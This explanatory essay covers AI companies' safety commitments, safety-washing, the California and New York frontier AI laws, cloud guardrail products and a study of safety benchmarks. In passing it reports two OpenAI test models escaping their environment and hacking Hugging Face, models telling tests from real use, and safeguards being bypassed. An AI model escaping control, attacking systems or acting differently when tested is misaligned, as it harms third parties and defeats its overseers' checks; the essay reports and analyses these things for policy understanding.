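# AI companies' safety commitments and safety as a selling point

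## What AI companies mean by safety, and why they promise it

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence, whether an abusive chatbot reply or a weapon that kills thousands of people. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, do much of this work themselves. They sell safety tools to businesses and sign pledges to governments. They also publish policies on how they will handle dangerous models and fund research on catastrophic risk, the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties, very large-scale damage or loss of human control.

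The word "safety" covers all of these activities, though each has its own audience and its own list of harms. A company can be good at one and poor at another, so praise or blame for its "safety" means little unless readers know which activity it refers to.

### Four things called safety

The plainest use of "safety" is commercial. A responsible-AI product is a tool or service that a company sells to make AI use safer or easier to govern. A common kind is the guardrail, software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks or changes anything that breaks a policy. A bank might buy one to stop its website chatbot from insulting customers or revealing another customer's account details. These are ordinary business harms, and the promise of safety is made to the buyer, who can check it by sending the guardrail test messages and counting what gets through. Outside researchers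 can attack such safeguards too. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert review with advisers from 30 countries, reported that attackers who had ten tries at a major model got past its safeguards about half the time.

Voluntary commitments are public promises that no law required when the company made them. They are addressed to governments and, through them, to the public, and they cover whichever harms the text names. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and reducing them, and four more joined later. Anyone can check whether a company has published a protocol, but it is much harder to tell whether the company follows it. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the AI testing organisation METR counted twelve companies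 with published protocols in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signers had none.

The protocols are safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company tests its strongest models for severe risks and what it does with the results. Most are built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that are meant to trigger stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before such a model is released. At the higher "Critical" threshold, where a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Of the twelve frameworks METR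 surveyed, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development.

Regulators, researchers and the company's own staff read these documents, but the company usually runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a line. Outsiders mostly see the results in a system card, the report a company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found such evaluation reports hard to interpret because they leave out details. They add that many frameworks don't explain how a given capability would lead to real-world harm, so readers have to guess how much risk the company considers acceptable.

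The last kind of safety work is research on catastrophic risk, such as work on detecting deception by a model or keeping control of one that acts on its own. It is mainly for other researchers, though recruits and journalists also read it. Researchers can check the results if the paper describes its methods fully and they have a comparable model to work on, but only a few companies have the strongest models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complained in *Safetywashing* that the field "remains poorly defined and inconsistently measured", so it is not always clear what a given paper contributes.

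The boundaries between these activities are not fixed. Cohere's safety framework covers discriminatory outputs and insecure computer code, and NVIDIA's lists unlawful discrimination alongside nuclear and biological weapons. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the next full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), left those out and kept to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A company can reasonably call its work on bias "safety", because a less biased system is safer for the people it would have treated unfairly. It becomes a problem when a company answers a question about one harm with evidence about another.

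### Safety-washing

Scholl (2022) proposed a word for that, "safetywashing", in a post of the same name on the internet forum LessWrong. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl's example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. Chevron spends little on the preserve and, by the account Scholl relied on, many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl added that the account came from a book hostile to Chevron and might mislead. An older example is hotels' use of cards to ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet, which also cuts the hotels' laundry bills.

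Scholl thought the towel cards probably do a little good, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. So greenwashing can occur without a lie or a bad result, and so can safety-washing, which here means presenting work or promises as contributing more to safety than they do. Scholl's AI example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every piece of software through its programming interface, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A company can also safety-wash by choosing a definition of safety that suits it, or by setting up a safety team and showing it to reporters while giving it no power over releases.

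The term "safety-washing" is closely related to "ethics washing", which critics already used for companies that publish principles of AI ethics and carry on as before. The complaint is the same but covers only safety. Researchers have since also used the term in a more technical sense, for passing off a general gain in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

Readers of the early forum discussions noticed a weakness in the comparison with greenwashing. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a factory's emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI company is, and experts disagree about which risks are real. Critics can therefore use the term "safety-washing" unfairly against anyone who works on a different risk, such as someone who thinks human extinction from AI is far-fetched and works on making medical systems more reliable.

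A company that reports tests it never ran has made a false claim, which internal records or a whistleblower can expose. If a company answers a question about biological weapons with an accurate figure for blocked hate speech, the answer may be true, but it is irrelevant, like Chevron's butterflies, and a reader can see this by remembering the question. If a company sincerely promises to hold back a dangerous model, then releases it two years later because waiting has become ruinously expensive, it has broken its word, but it was not safety-washing when it made the promise. It would be safety-washing if it kept advertising the promise after privately giving up on it. Outsiders have trouble telling these situations apart because the difference depends on what the company's managers believed and when.

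### Why companies promise, and when a promise holds

Companies make these promises partly because buyers cannot check how safe a model is. A business that licenses a model can measure its speed, its price and how often it gets answers wrong. But it cannot tell whether someone could steal the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or what the developer would do if a test found something alarming a week before launch. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers could miss dangerous abilities before release, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

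Buyers, regulators and job applicants therefore rely on signals. A signal is informative only if it is harder for a careless company to send than for a careful one. Either company can write a web page of safety principles in an afternoon, so having one doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Letting outsiders test an unreleased model is a better signal, because the careless company has more to fear from what they find. Holding back a finished product is better still, at least when the company gives up revenue by doing so.

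Promises work the same way. A promise holds when breaking it would cost the company more than keeping it. Call the cost of keeping it K, the fine for breaking it F, the loss of reputation R (departing customers and staff, more hostile regulators) and the chance that anyone finds out p. For a company that counts only money, the condition is

p × (F + R) > K

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards are ready, and the safeguards are late. Waiting for them would cost the company $4 billion in sales lost to rivals, while the fine for releasing the model without them is $1 million (both figures are invented). If the company is sure to be found out, keeping the promise is more profitable only if the damage to its reputation would otherwise exceed $3.999 billion. If the chance of discovery is one in two, the damage would have to exceed $7.999 billion. The fine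 has little effect on the decision because it is only one four-thousandth of the cost of waiting.

Real companies also have motives other than money. Some of their leaders and staff plainly worry about catastrophe, and a company might keep an expensive promise for that reason alone. But outsiders cannot observe this motive either, and it may not survive changes of management or pressure from shareholders.

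When a company promises to stop at some dangerous level of ability, its models are usually well short of that level, so the promise requires almost no sacrifice. Keeping it becomes harder later, when the models are close to that level and competitors are close behind. Any pause commitment has this problem, including Anthropic's promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards were not ready.

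A little evidence suggests that companies do better at fulfilling commitments that outsiders can check. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can look for a watermark but cannot inspect a company's internal security. Watermarking may also be cheaper, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

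### From pledges to laws

A law can change the sum by raising the fine or by making discovery more likely. The main commitments and laws came in this order:

- **July 2023.** Leading AI companies give the White House a set of voluntary commitments.
- **May 2024.** Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- **September 2024.** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a broader bill on the most advanced models.
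- **2025.** The European Union issues its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
- **September 2025.** Newsom signs SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which takes effect in January 2026.
- **December 2025.** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU Code gives companies guidance under the EU's AI Act, and its measures apply to the companies that sign it. Its threshold rules are stricter than those in most company frameworks. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This requirement prevents a company from setting only tiers that its model has already reached. Like several other schemes from the same year, the Code also relies heavily on transparency, model evaluations and incident reporting.

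**What SB 53 requires.** According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

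A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which third parties were involved, which it can do in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

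All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

The law forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere promise that a company later fails to keep is therefore generally legal, and a true but irrelevant claim would be illegal only if a court found it misleading.

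The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that makes a false statement breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

SB 53's list of violations includes a company's failure to follow its own framework, which makes a voluntary policy enforceable. But the law sets no thresholds of its own and never requires a company to pause. A company that finds its framework inconvenient can rewrite it and publish its reasons, so the legal risk is in breaking a rule before changing it.

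Defenders of this design think it is about right for now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the logic as letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards while giving the state the means to verify their claims.

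An incident in July 2026 showed how high the law's reporting threshold is. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident did not meet the threshold. That is unsurprising, because three of the statute's four kinds of critical incident require an injury, a death or harm on the catastrophic scale, and the fourth requires a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The public knows about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says Newsom should have signed his earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047.

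The final version of New York's law is close to California's, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York differs in requiring large developers to register with the state and in giving all frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states exempt the incident reports from public records law, so outsiders cannot obtain them on request. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

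### Amendments and federal law

New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act before it took effect. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* records that fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, with a further $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures. Even the original $30 million fine would have been less than one per cent of the $4 billion delay in the example above.

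In California, the pressure has been for stricter AI law, and some of it has come from OpenAI. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked on August 21 for it to cover models still in training or evaluation. The legislative session ended ten days later. In September, Newsom signed two AI auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, both of which OpenAI supported. According to *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026), one sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Later that month, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Newsom had told state agencies to draw up AI safety regulations.

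SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts, or overrides, state rules on the subject. In November 2026 California and New York were still acting as though no federal law had preempted their rules. Ziosi and colleagues were advising California on how to carry out SB 53, and New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The companies' own preferences are less clear. OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety requirements. Three weeks later, executives of top AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

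## Safety sold as a cloud service: content filters and guardrails

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell guardrails alongside the AI models they rent out through their cloud services. These guardrails are meant to prevent everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving investment advice that the business using it has no licence to give. Most businesses that pay for AI safety are worried about harms like these, which are smaller than the catastrophes that California's and New York's laws address.

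Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Bedrock Guardrails. The user guide, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, lists six safeguards. Content filters look for hate, insults, sexual material, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model. The other five let a customer ban topics, ban words, hide personal information, check an answer against a source document, or check it against a set of logical rules. AWS suggests using the word filter to block swearing and competitors' names, so customers can also use this safety product for commercial purposes.

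The guardrails in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, use classifiers (models trained to sort text or images into categories) from the company's Azure AI Content Safety service. The risks Microsoft lists include hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, copyrighted text and leaks of personal information. Google's Model Armor covers similar risks and, like Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, also works with models that other companies host.

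Guardrails from AWS, Azure and Google are all cheap. AWS's price page, *Amazon Bedrock*, lists content filters at $0.15 per thousand "text units" of up to 1,000 characters each. The price was five times as high until December 2024, when AWS announced the cut in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). In AWS's own example, a support chatbot that answers 1,000 questions an hour costs 90 cents an hour for content filters and banned topics together. For a million characters, the most that a thousand text units can hold, Azure's service costs $0.38, according to Turbo360, which publishes a guide to Azure costs. Google's costs about $0.025 at the rate in Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, once a customer has used up a free monthly allowance. Prices this low suggest that the companies sell guardrails partly to make buyers comfortable about renting the models. AWS advertises its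 controls with the line "Deploy generative AI with confidence".

### One request, step by step

A customer whose parcel is late might type "I hate you! You are so stupid." into a shop's chatbot. Microsoft uses these words as an example of mild hate. The guardrail checks the message against every policy the shop has switched on. AWS runs these checks in parallel to save time, according to its *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

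A classifier scores the message for each category of harm. AWS and Google score how confident the classifier is that the message belongs in the category, while Microsoft scores how severe the content is. AWS's classifier might well be highly confident that the parcel message is an insult, but Microsoft's grades it "low" because it is mild.

The guardrail then compares the score with a threshold. By default, Microsoft blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity and above, so the angry customer's message would go through. When a guardrail blocks a message, Microsoft returns an error that names the category. AWS returns a reply that the shop wrote in advance, and charges for the check but not for the model.

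Once the message passes, the model writes a reply, and the guardrail checks that too. The guardrail can replace the whole reply with the shop's standard message or, for personal information, mask only the sensitive part. The shop pays for the model's reply even if the guardrail blocks it. Microsoft has two more checkpoints in preview for agents, AI systems that use other software on a user's behalf. One scans what the agent is about to send to a tool, and the other scans what the tool sends back.

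As a last step, AWS customers can store a record of each request that shows when and how the guardrail intervened. Google keeps no content unless the customer turns on logging. Its service also has an "inspect only" mode, which records violations without stopping them, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends that customers start there. That mode is useful only if the customer has also turned on logging.

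### Who sets the threshold, and who answers for it

The customer sets how strict the filter is, but the setting names are misleading because "High" means opposite things on different platforms. On AWS, "High" is the strictest setting and blocks content even when the classifier has only low confidence that it is harmful, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. On Google and Microsoft, "High" is the most lenient setting other than no filtering. Google's flags only near-certain violations, and Microsoft's flags only the most severe content.

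| | Bedrock Guardrails | Azure AI Content Safety | Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Confidence | Severity | Confidence |
| What "High" blocks | The most | The least | The least |
| Price per million characters of text | $0.15 for content filters | $0.38 | About $0.025 |

Microsoft's documentation calls "High" the "most restrictive setting" and "Low" the least restrictive, but by its own description "Low" flags everything that "High" does and more. An administrator who trusted the label and chose "High" for a children's homework app would let through bullying, which Microsoft grades as medium.

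The vendors keep some control. Microsoft lets only approved customers switch off its main filters, and Google's filter for child sexual abuse material is always on. AWS has a "None" setting for each content category. All three let a company's administrators set minimum protections for everyone else in the company. But on Microsoft's platform, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model underneath it, so lenient settings on an agent override strict ones on the model.

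Customers are also expected to do their own testing. AWS updates its classifiers automatically and recommends that customers keep testing their guardrails, because updates can make earlier results outdated. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers in eight languages, warns that quality may vary in others, and tells customers to do their own testing in all cases. Google's Model Armor can only return a verdict, so the customer's application or another connected service has to do the blocking. AWS also advises customers to anticipate misuse and define their own "risk tolerance".

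The vendor supplies a classifier, and the customer decides how much harm to accept and finds out whether the classifier keeps harm within that limit. The contract and local law determine who pays for the damage after a failure. In practice, when a shop's chatbot reveals a person's address, that person will complain to the shop first.

### "Up to 88%"

AWS advertises percentages, which the guides to Microsoft's and Google's guardrails do not. In 2024 the journalist Anirban Ghoshal reported the company's claim that its guardrails could block up to 85% of harmful content. The figure later rose to 88%, and AWS has worded it in at least three ways:

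- "detects harmful multimodal content with up to 88% accuracy", in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, from April 2025
- "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content", on the product page, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*
- "blocking up to 88% more undesirable and harmful multimodal content", in an AWS article that HKU SPACE's *Build responsible AI applications with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* reposts

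"Multimodal" here means text and images. Recall, accuracy and "88% more" are three different quantities. Recall is the share of harmful content that a filter blocks. Accuracy is the share of all decisions, on both harmless and harmful content, that the filter gets right. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is 99.9% accurate. "88% more" compares the filter with some baseline. If a model by itself refused 400 of 1,000 harmful requests, 88% more would be 752.

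Neither the April 2025 announcement nor the product page gives the dataset, the filter setting or the rate of false alarms. "Up to 88%" is also only a maximum, presumably the best result on some category or test. A filter that blocked 88% of violent images and 30% of images in every other category would meet it. Consumer-protection law can apply to misleading product claims, but this one would be hard to prove false.

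The other headline figure, 99%, is for Automated Reasoning checks, which test answers against logical rules rather than screening for harmful content. A customer uploads a document such as a staff leave policy, Bedrock turns it into formal rules, and the software checks whether the model's answers follow from them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". That wording leaves open how many wrong answers get through, since a checker that approved everything would also detect every correct response. AWS also promises "provable assurance", which is fair for the logic, but the proof depends on the rules being correct. If Bedrock misreads the leave policy, the software will approve wrong answers that follow from the faulty rules. AWS does have customers test and refine the rules before relying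 on them.

### What outside testers found

In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, on more than 100,000 examples. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policies, such as social networks' conduct rules, bar associations' guidance and the EU's AI Act. They then had language models with few restrictions write text that broke each rule, along with harmless text on the same subject. The harmless text tests whether a filter reacts to a topic or a word instead of the writer's intent.

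The figures below are recall: the percentage of rule-breaking examples that the guardrail flagged.

| Domain | Bedrock Guardrails | Azure AI Content Safety | Best of the 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (online communities) | 49.9 | 10.7 | 88.3 |
| Finance | 53.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 |
| Law | 33.1 | 0.3 | 86.6 |
| Education | 43.9 | 1.8 | 84.4 |
| Code generation | 37.4 | 0.1 | 56.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 79.7 | 1.8 | 90.2 |

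Bedrock did not reach 88% in any domain. This does not refute AWS's claim, which is for "up to" 88% and also covers images, but 53% is well below what a bank might expect after reading the product page.

Azure's zero in finance mostly shows that the service was the wrong tool for the test, since its four main harm categories do not include fraud or forged court filings. Social media is a fairer test because the product is meant to catch hate and bullying, but its 10.7% result there is still poor. This may be partly because many posts break a platform's rules without being severe enough to cross Microsoft's threshold. Different settings would give different results for either company.

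The examples are also synthetic, and real ones from customers may be easier or harder to classify. But other guardrails did far better on the same examples, so the test's difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Two of the paper's authors work at Virtue AI, an AI security company. Kang and colleagues also found that larger guardrail models were not reliably better than smaller ones, and that newer versions in a series covered more risks but sometimes did worse on common ones. All 19 guardrails remained vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Google's Model Armor was not among those tested.

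### A million requests

A filter with high recall may still not be worth having, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its filter catches 88% of the harmful ones but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. The 88% is AWS's figure, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
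| Harmful | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,830 | 949,170 | 1,000,000 |

The filter blocked most of the harmful requests, but of the 50,830 requests it blocked, only 880, or about 1.7%, were harmful.

A test set with equal numbers of good and bad examples makes a filter's flags look more reliable than they would be when harmful requests are rare. Bedrock's finance scores in Kang and colleagues' results imply that about four in five of the examples it flagged really did break a rule. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, a far lower share of the same filter's flags would be correct, because it would have many more harmless requests to flag by mistake.

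If the chatbot's owner tightens the threshold, the filter might catch 95% of harmful requests but wrongly block 10% of harmless ones. It would then stop 70 more harmful requests and block another 49,950 harmless ones, or about 714 for each additional harmful request stopped. Google advises against its strictest setting for hate speech and similar categories and suggests that customers start with "High", its most lenient setting, apparently because of this trade-off.

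The false alarms can also cost much more than the filter. Content filters for a million requests would cost about $450 if the messages were as long as those in AWS's chatbot example. If one in ten of the 49,950 wrongly blocked customers phoned the company instead, and each call cost $5, the calls would cost about $25,000. That gives a business good reason to loosen its filter, which it can do without telling anyone.

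### What a filter shows about the model behind it

Guardrails reduce abuse, data leaks and some legal risks, such as a bank's chatbot giving investment advice, but they don't change the model itself. A model that can find security flaws in other companies' software can still do so when a customer loosens the filter, when its developer uses it internally without one, or when a thief runs a stolen copy.

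A filter would also be a poor way to discover that a model had aims of its own. Bedrock Guardrails does not check reasoning blocks, the text in which some models work through a problem before they answer. Model Armor judges each prompt and response without reference to the rest of the conversation, so it could miss a plan that an agent carried out in ordinary-looking steps. Microsoft's Task Adherence, a preview feature, comes closest. It looks for agents whose actions don't match the user's instructions, and might catch one that deletes files when asked to sort them. Developers run separate tests under their safety frameworks to assess whether a model could help design a pathogen.

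Filters can still matter for catastrophic risk when a developer applies them to its own model and customers cannot remove them. Anthropic uses such filters to offer one model as both a general product and a restricted one, Claude Mythos.

### Certificates

Cloud companies also use certificates to sell safety. The main one for AI is for meeting ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. AWS announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

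The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The organisation has to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, decide who is responsible for them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks that it does these things within a stated scope, which may be a few named services rather than the whole company.

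An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is useful to a buyer's purchasing department, which would otherwise have to ask each supplier the same questions. It also costs more to obtain than a web page of principles, so it has some value as a signal. But it covers a management process, not a model. The standard sets no minimum recall for a filter and no limit on a model's abilities. A company whose filter missed half of all harmful requests could still hold the certificate if it had assessed the problem and was managing it under its own procedures.

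### The case for selling everyday safety

Content filters are useful even if they seem trivial beside catastrophic risks, because a hospital or retailer that puts a chatbot online is far more likely to leak a patient's details or misstate its refund policy than to contribute to a catastrophe. Google markets Model Armor as protection against leaked customer data, incorrect policy information and offensive replies that damage a brand. Customers can reduce these risks themselves, but they have little control over whether a frontier model can design weapons. If cloud companies addressed only the risk of extinction, these customers would have no protection against the more likely harms.

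Separate filters are also easier to update. Despite the failures they found, Kang and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is expensive and slow, whereas a company can quickly adapt a small guardrail model when its policies change. A filter that stops half of the harmful requests a model would otherwise have answered is worth a few hundred dollars to most businesses, as long as its false alarms are tolerable. Buyers can test for themselves how many harmful requests a filter stops and how often it raises false alarms.

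That defence works for a product described as a content filter, but it is weaker for some of the advertising. AWS promises "comprehensive safeguards against harmful content and AI risks", and no content filter is a comprehensive safeguard against AI risks. AWS also calls Guardrails the only responsible-AI offering from a major cloud provider that lets customers build safety, privacy and truthfulness safeguards. But Microsoft also lists filters for harmful content, personal information and answers that stray from their sources, although the last two are still in preview.

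## What counts as safety research: benchmarks and company papers

An outsider can check a content filter more easily than a claim about safety research. When a developer says its new model is safer than the last one, the evidence is often a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models to compare them. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They found that 94% of the 2,182 safety papers relied on automated metrics, so if the usual metrics are faulty, much of the field's evidence is faulty too.

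Ren and colleagues, whose 2024 study gave "safetywashing" its technical meaning, suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. A larger model contains more knowledge and misinterprets fewer questions, so it tends to score higher on almost any test, including one with "truth" or "ethics" in its name. A company could train a larger model, report the higher score and call it progress on safety.

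### How the study worked

Most of the study's researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. They collected the scores of 26 chat models, all with downloadable weights, on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores varied more.

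They then applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one model to the next. That sum is the model's capability score. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, and 78.3% for a separate set of 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. Models that are good at one of these tests therefore tend to be good at the rest. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 series to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a much larger model from the French company Mistral.

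Finally, they took the same models' scores on a safety benchmark, reversed them where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated their rank correlation with the capability scores. A rank correlation is 100% if both sets of scores put the models in the same order, −100% if the orders are opposite, and about zero if they are unrelated.

Ren and colleagues judged what counts as a high correlation by checking how closely the capability benchmarks correlated with one another. The average was 67.5%, and they treated anything below 40% as low. A "safety" benchmark that correlates with capability at around 67.5% is hard to tell apart from another capability test.

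### Five invented models

A safety score can rise even when nobody has made a model safer. Suppose five models take a knowledge test and a maths test. Because there are only two tests and their results rise together, the method weights them equally. The capability score is then the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2.

The models also take a "truthfulness" benchmark of 100 questions with four options each. Every model answers correctly when it has learned the answer and guesses otherwise, so it gets a quarter of the remaining questions right by luck. In a separate test, testers press each model to contradict facts it has learned and record how often it refuses.

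| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Answers known | Truthfulness score | Refuses to lie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −1.9 | 20 | 40 | 69 |
| B | 40 | 20 | −1.1 | 36 | 52 | 72 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 0.0 | 52 | 64 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 0.8 | 68 | 76 | 68 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 2.2 | 84 | 88 | 71 |

Model A can reliably answer 20 questions and gets another 20 right by guessing, for a total of 40. Model E can reliably answer 84 and gets another 4 right by guessing, for a total of 88. The truthfulness and capability scores rank the models in the same order, so the correlation between them is 100%. The correlation between capability and refusing to lie is zero.

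A company that replaced model A with model E could truthfully advertise that its truthfulness score had more than doubled, but someone relying on the model not to lie would be only two percentage points better off. If the company instead trained model C to resist pressure, and its refusal rate rose from 70% to 85% while its capability score stayed at zero, Ren and colleagues would call this differential progress, meaning an improvement in safety beyond any gain in capability.

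### What they found

By Ren and colleagues' count, around half of the safety benchmarks they tested were closely tied to capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it should measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress on supervising models, using questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
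| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
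| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both machine ethics benchmarks, yet they are far apart in the table. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests how the model behaves. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring, because plausible arguments had often misled researchers about which benchmarks were independent of capability. Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, co-wrote both benchmarks, so the researchers were testing some of their own work.

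The results at the bottom of the table matter most for catastrophic risk. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and a model that gets more questions right receives a lower safety score. More capable models do worse, as expected, but this is still evidence against the idea that AI gets safer as it gets more capable, because the same growth in ability that raises a TruthfulQA score also gives a model more knowledge that a weapon-maker could use. The more capable models were also more sycophantic.

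### How far the argument goes

A property can be important even if the correlation is high. A model that invents fewer drug doses is safer for patients, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a bigger training run. The study argues that safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that larger models won't fix. That seems right for a researcher choosing a project, but a hospital using a current model still has to deal with its errors.

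A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, either. A benchmark that gave every model a random number would have a correlation near zero, and it would be useless. Ren and colleagues make the same point about their bias results, which suggest only that something other than capability drives the scores.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. If five models scored between 90.1 and 90.5 in order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but a new training method that raised one of them to 99 would still be a real advance. Ren and colleagues touch on this when they say the benchmarks most open to abuse have both a high correlation and a steep slope, meaning that scores climb quickly as capability rises.

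The sample is a weakness too. Eight of the 26 chat models are sizes of Qwen-1.5, so they are hardly independent, and with so few models a correlation of 33% could easily be chance. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and all date from 2024 or earlier. Correlations can change as models improve. The study gives the example of tests that use deliberately tricky text and images, which may once have measured something distinct from general performance but by 2024 mostly tracked it. The study's correlations are therefore a poor guide to how any one benchmark behaves with the much stronger models of 2026, though its method would work just as well on them.

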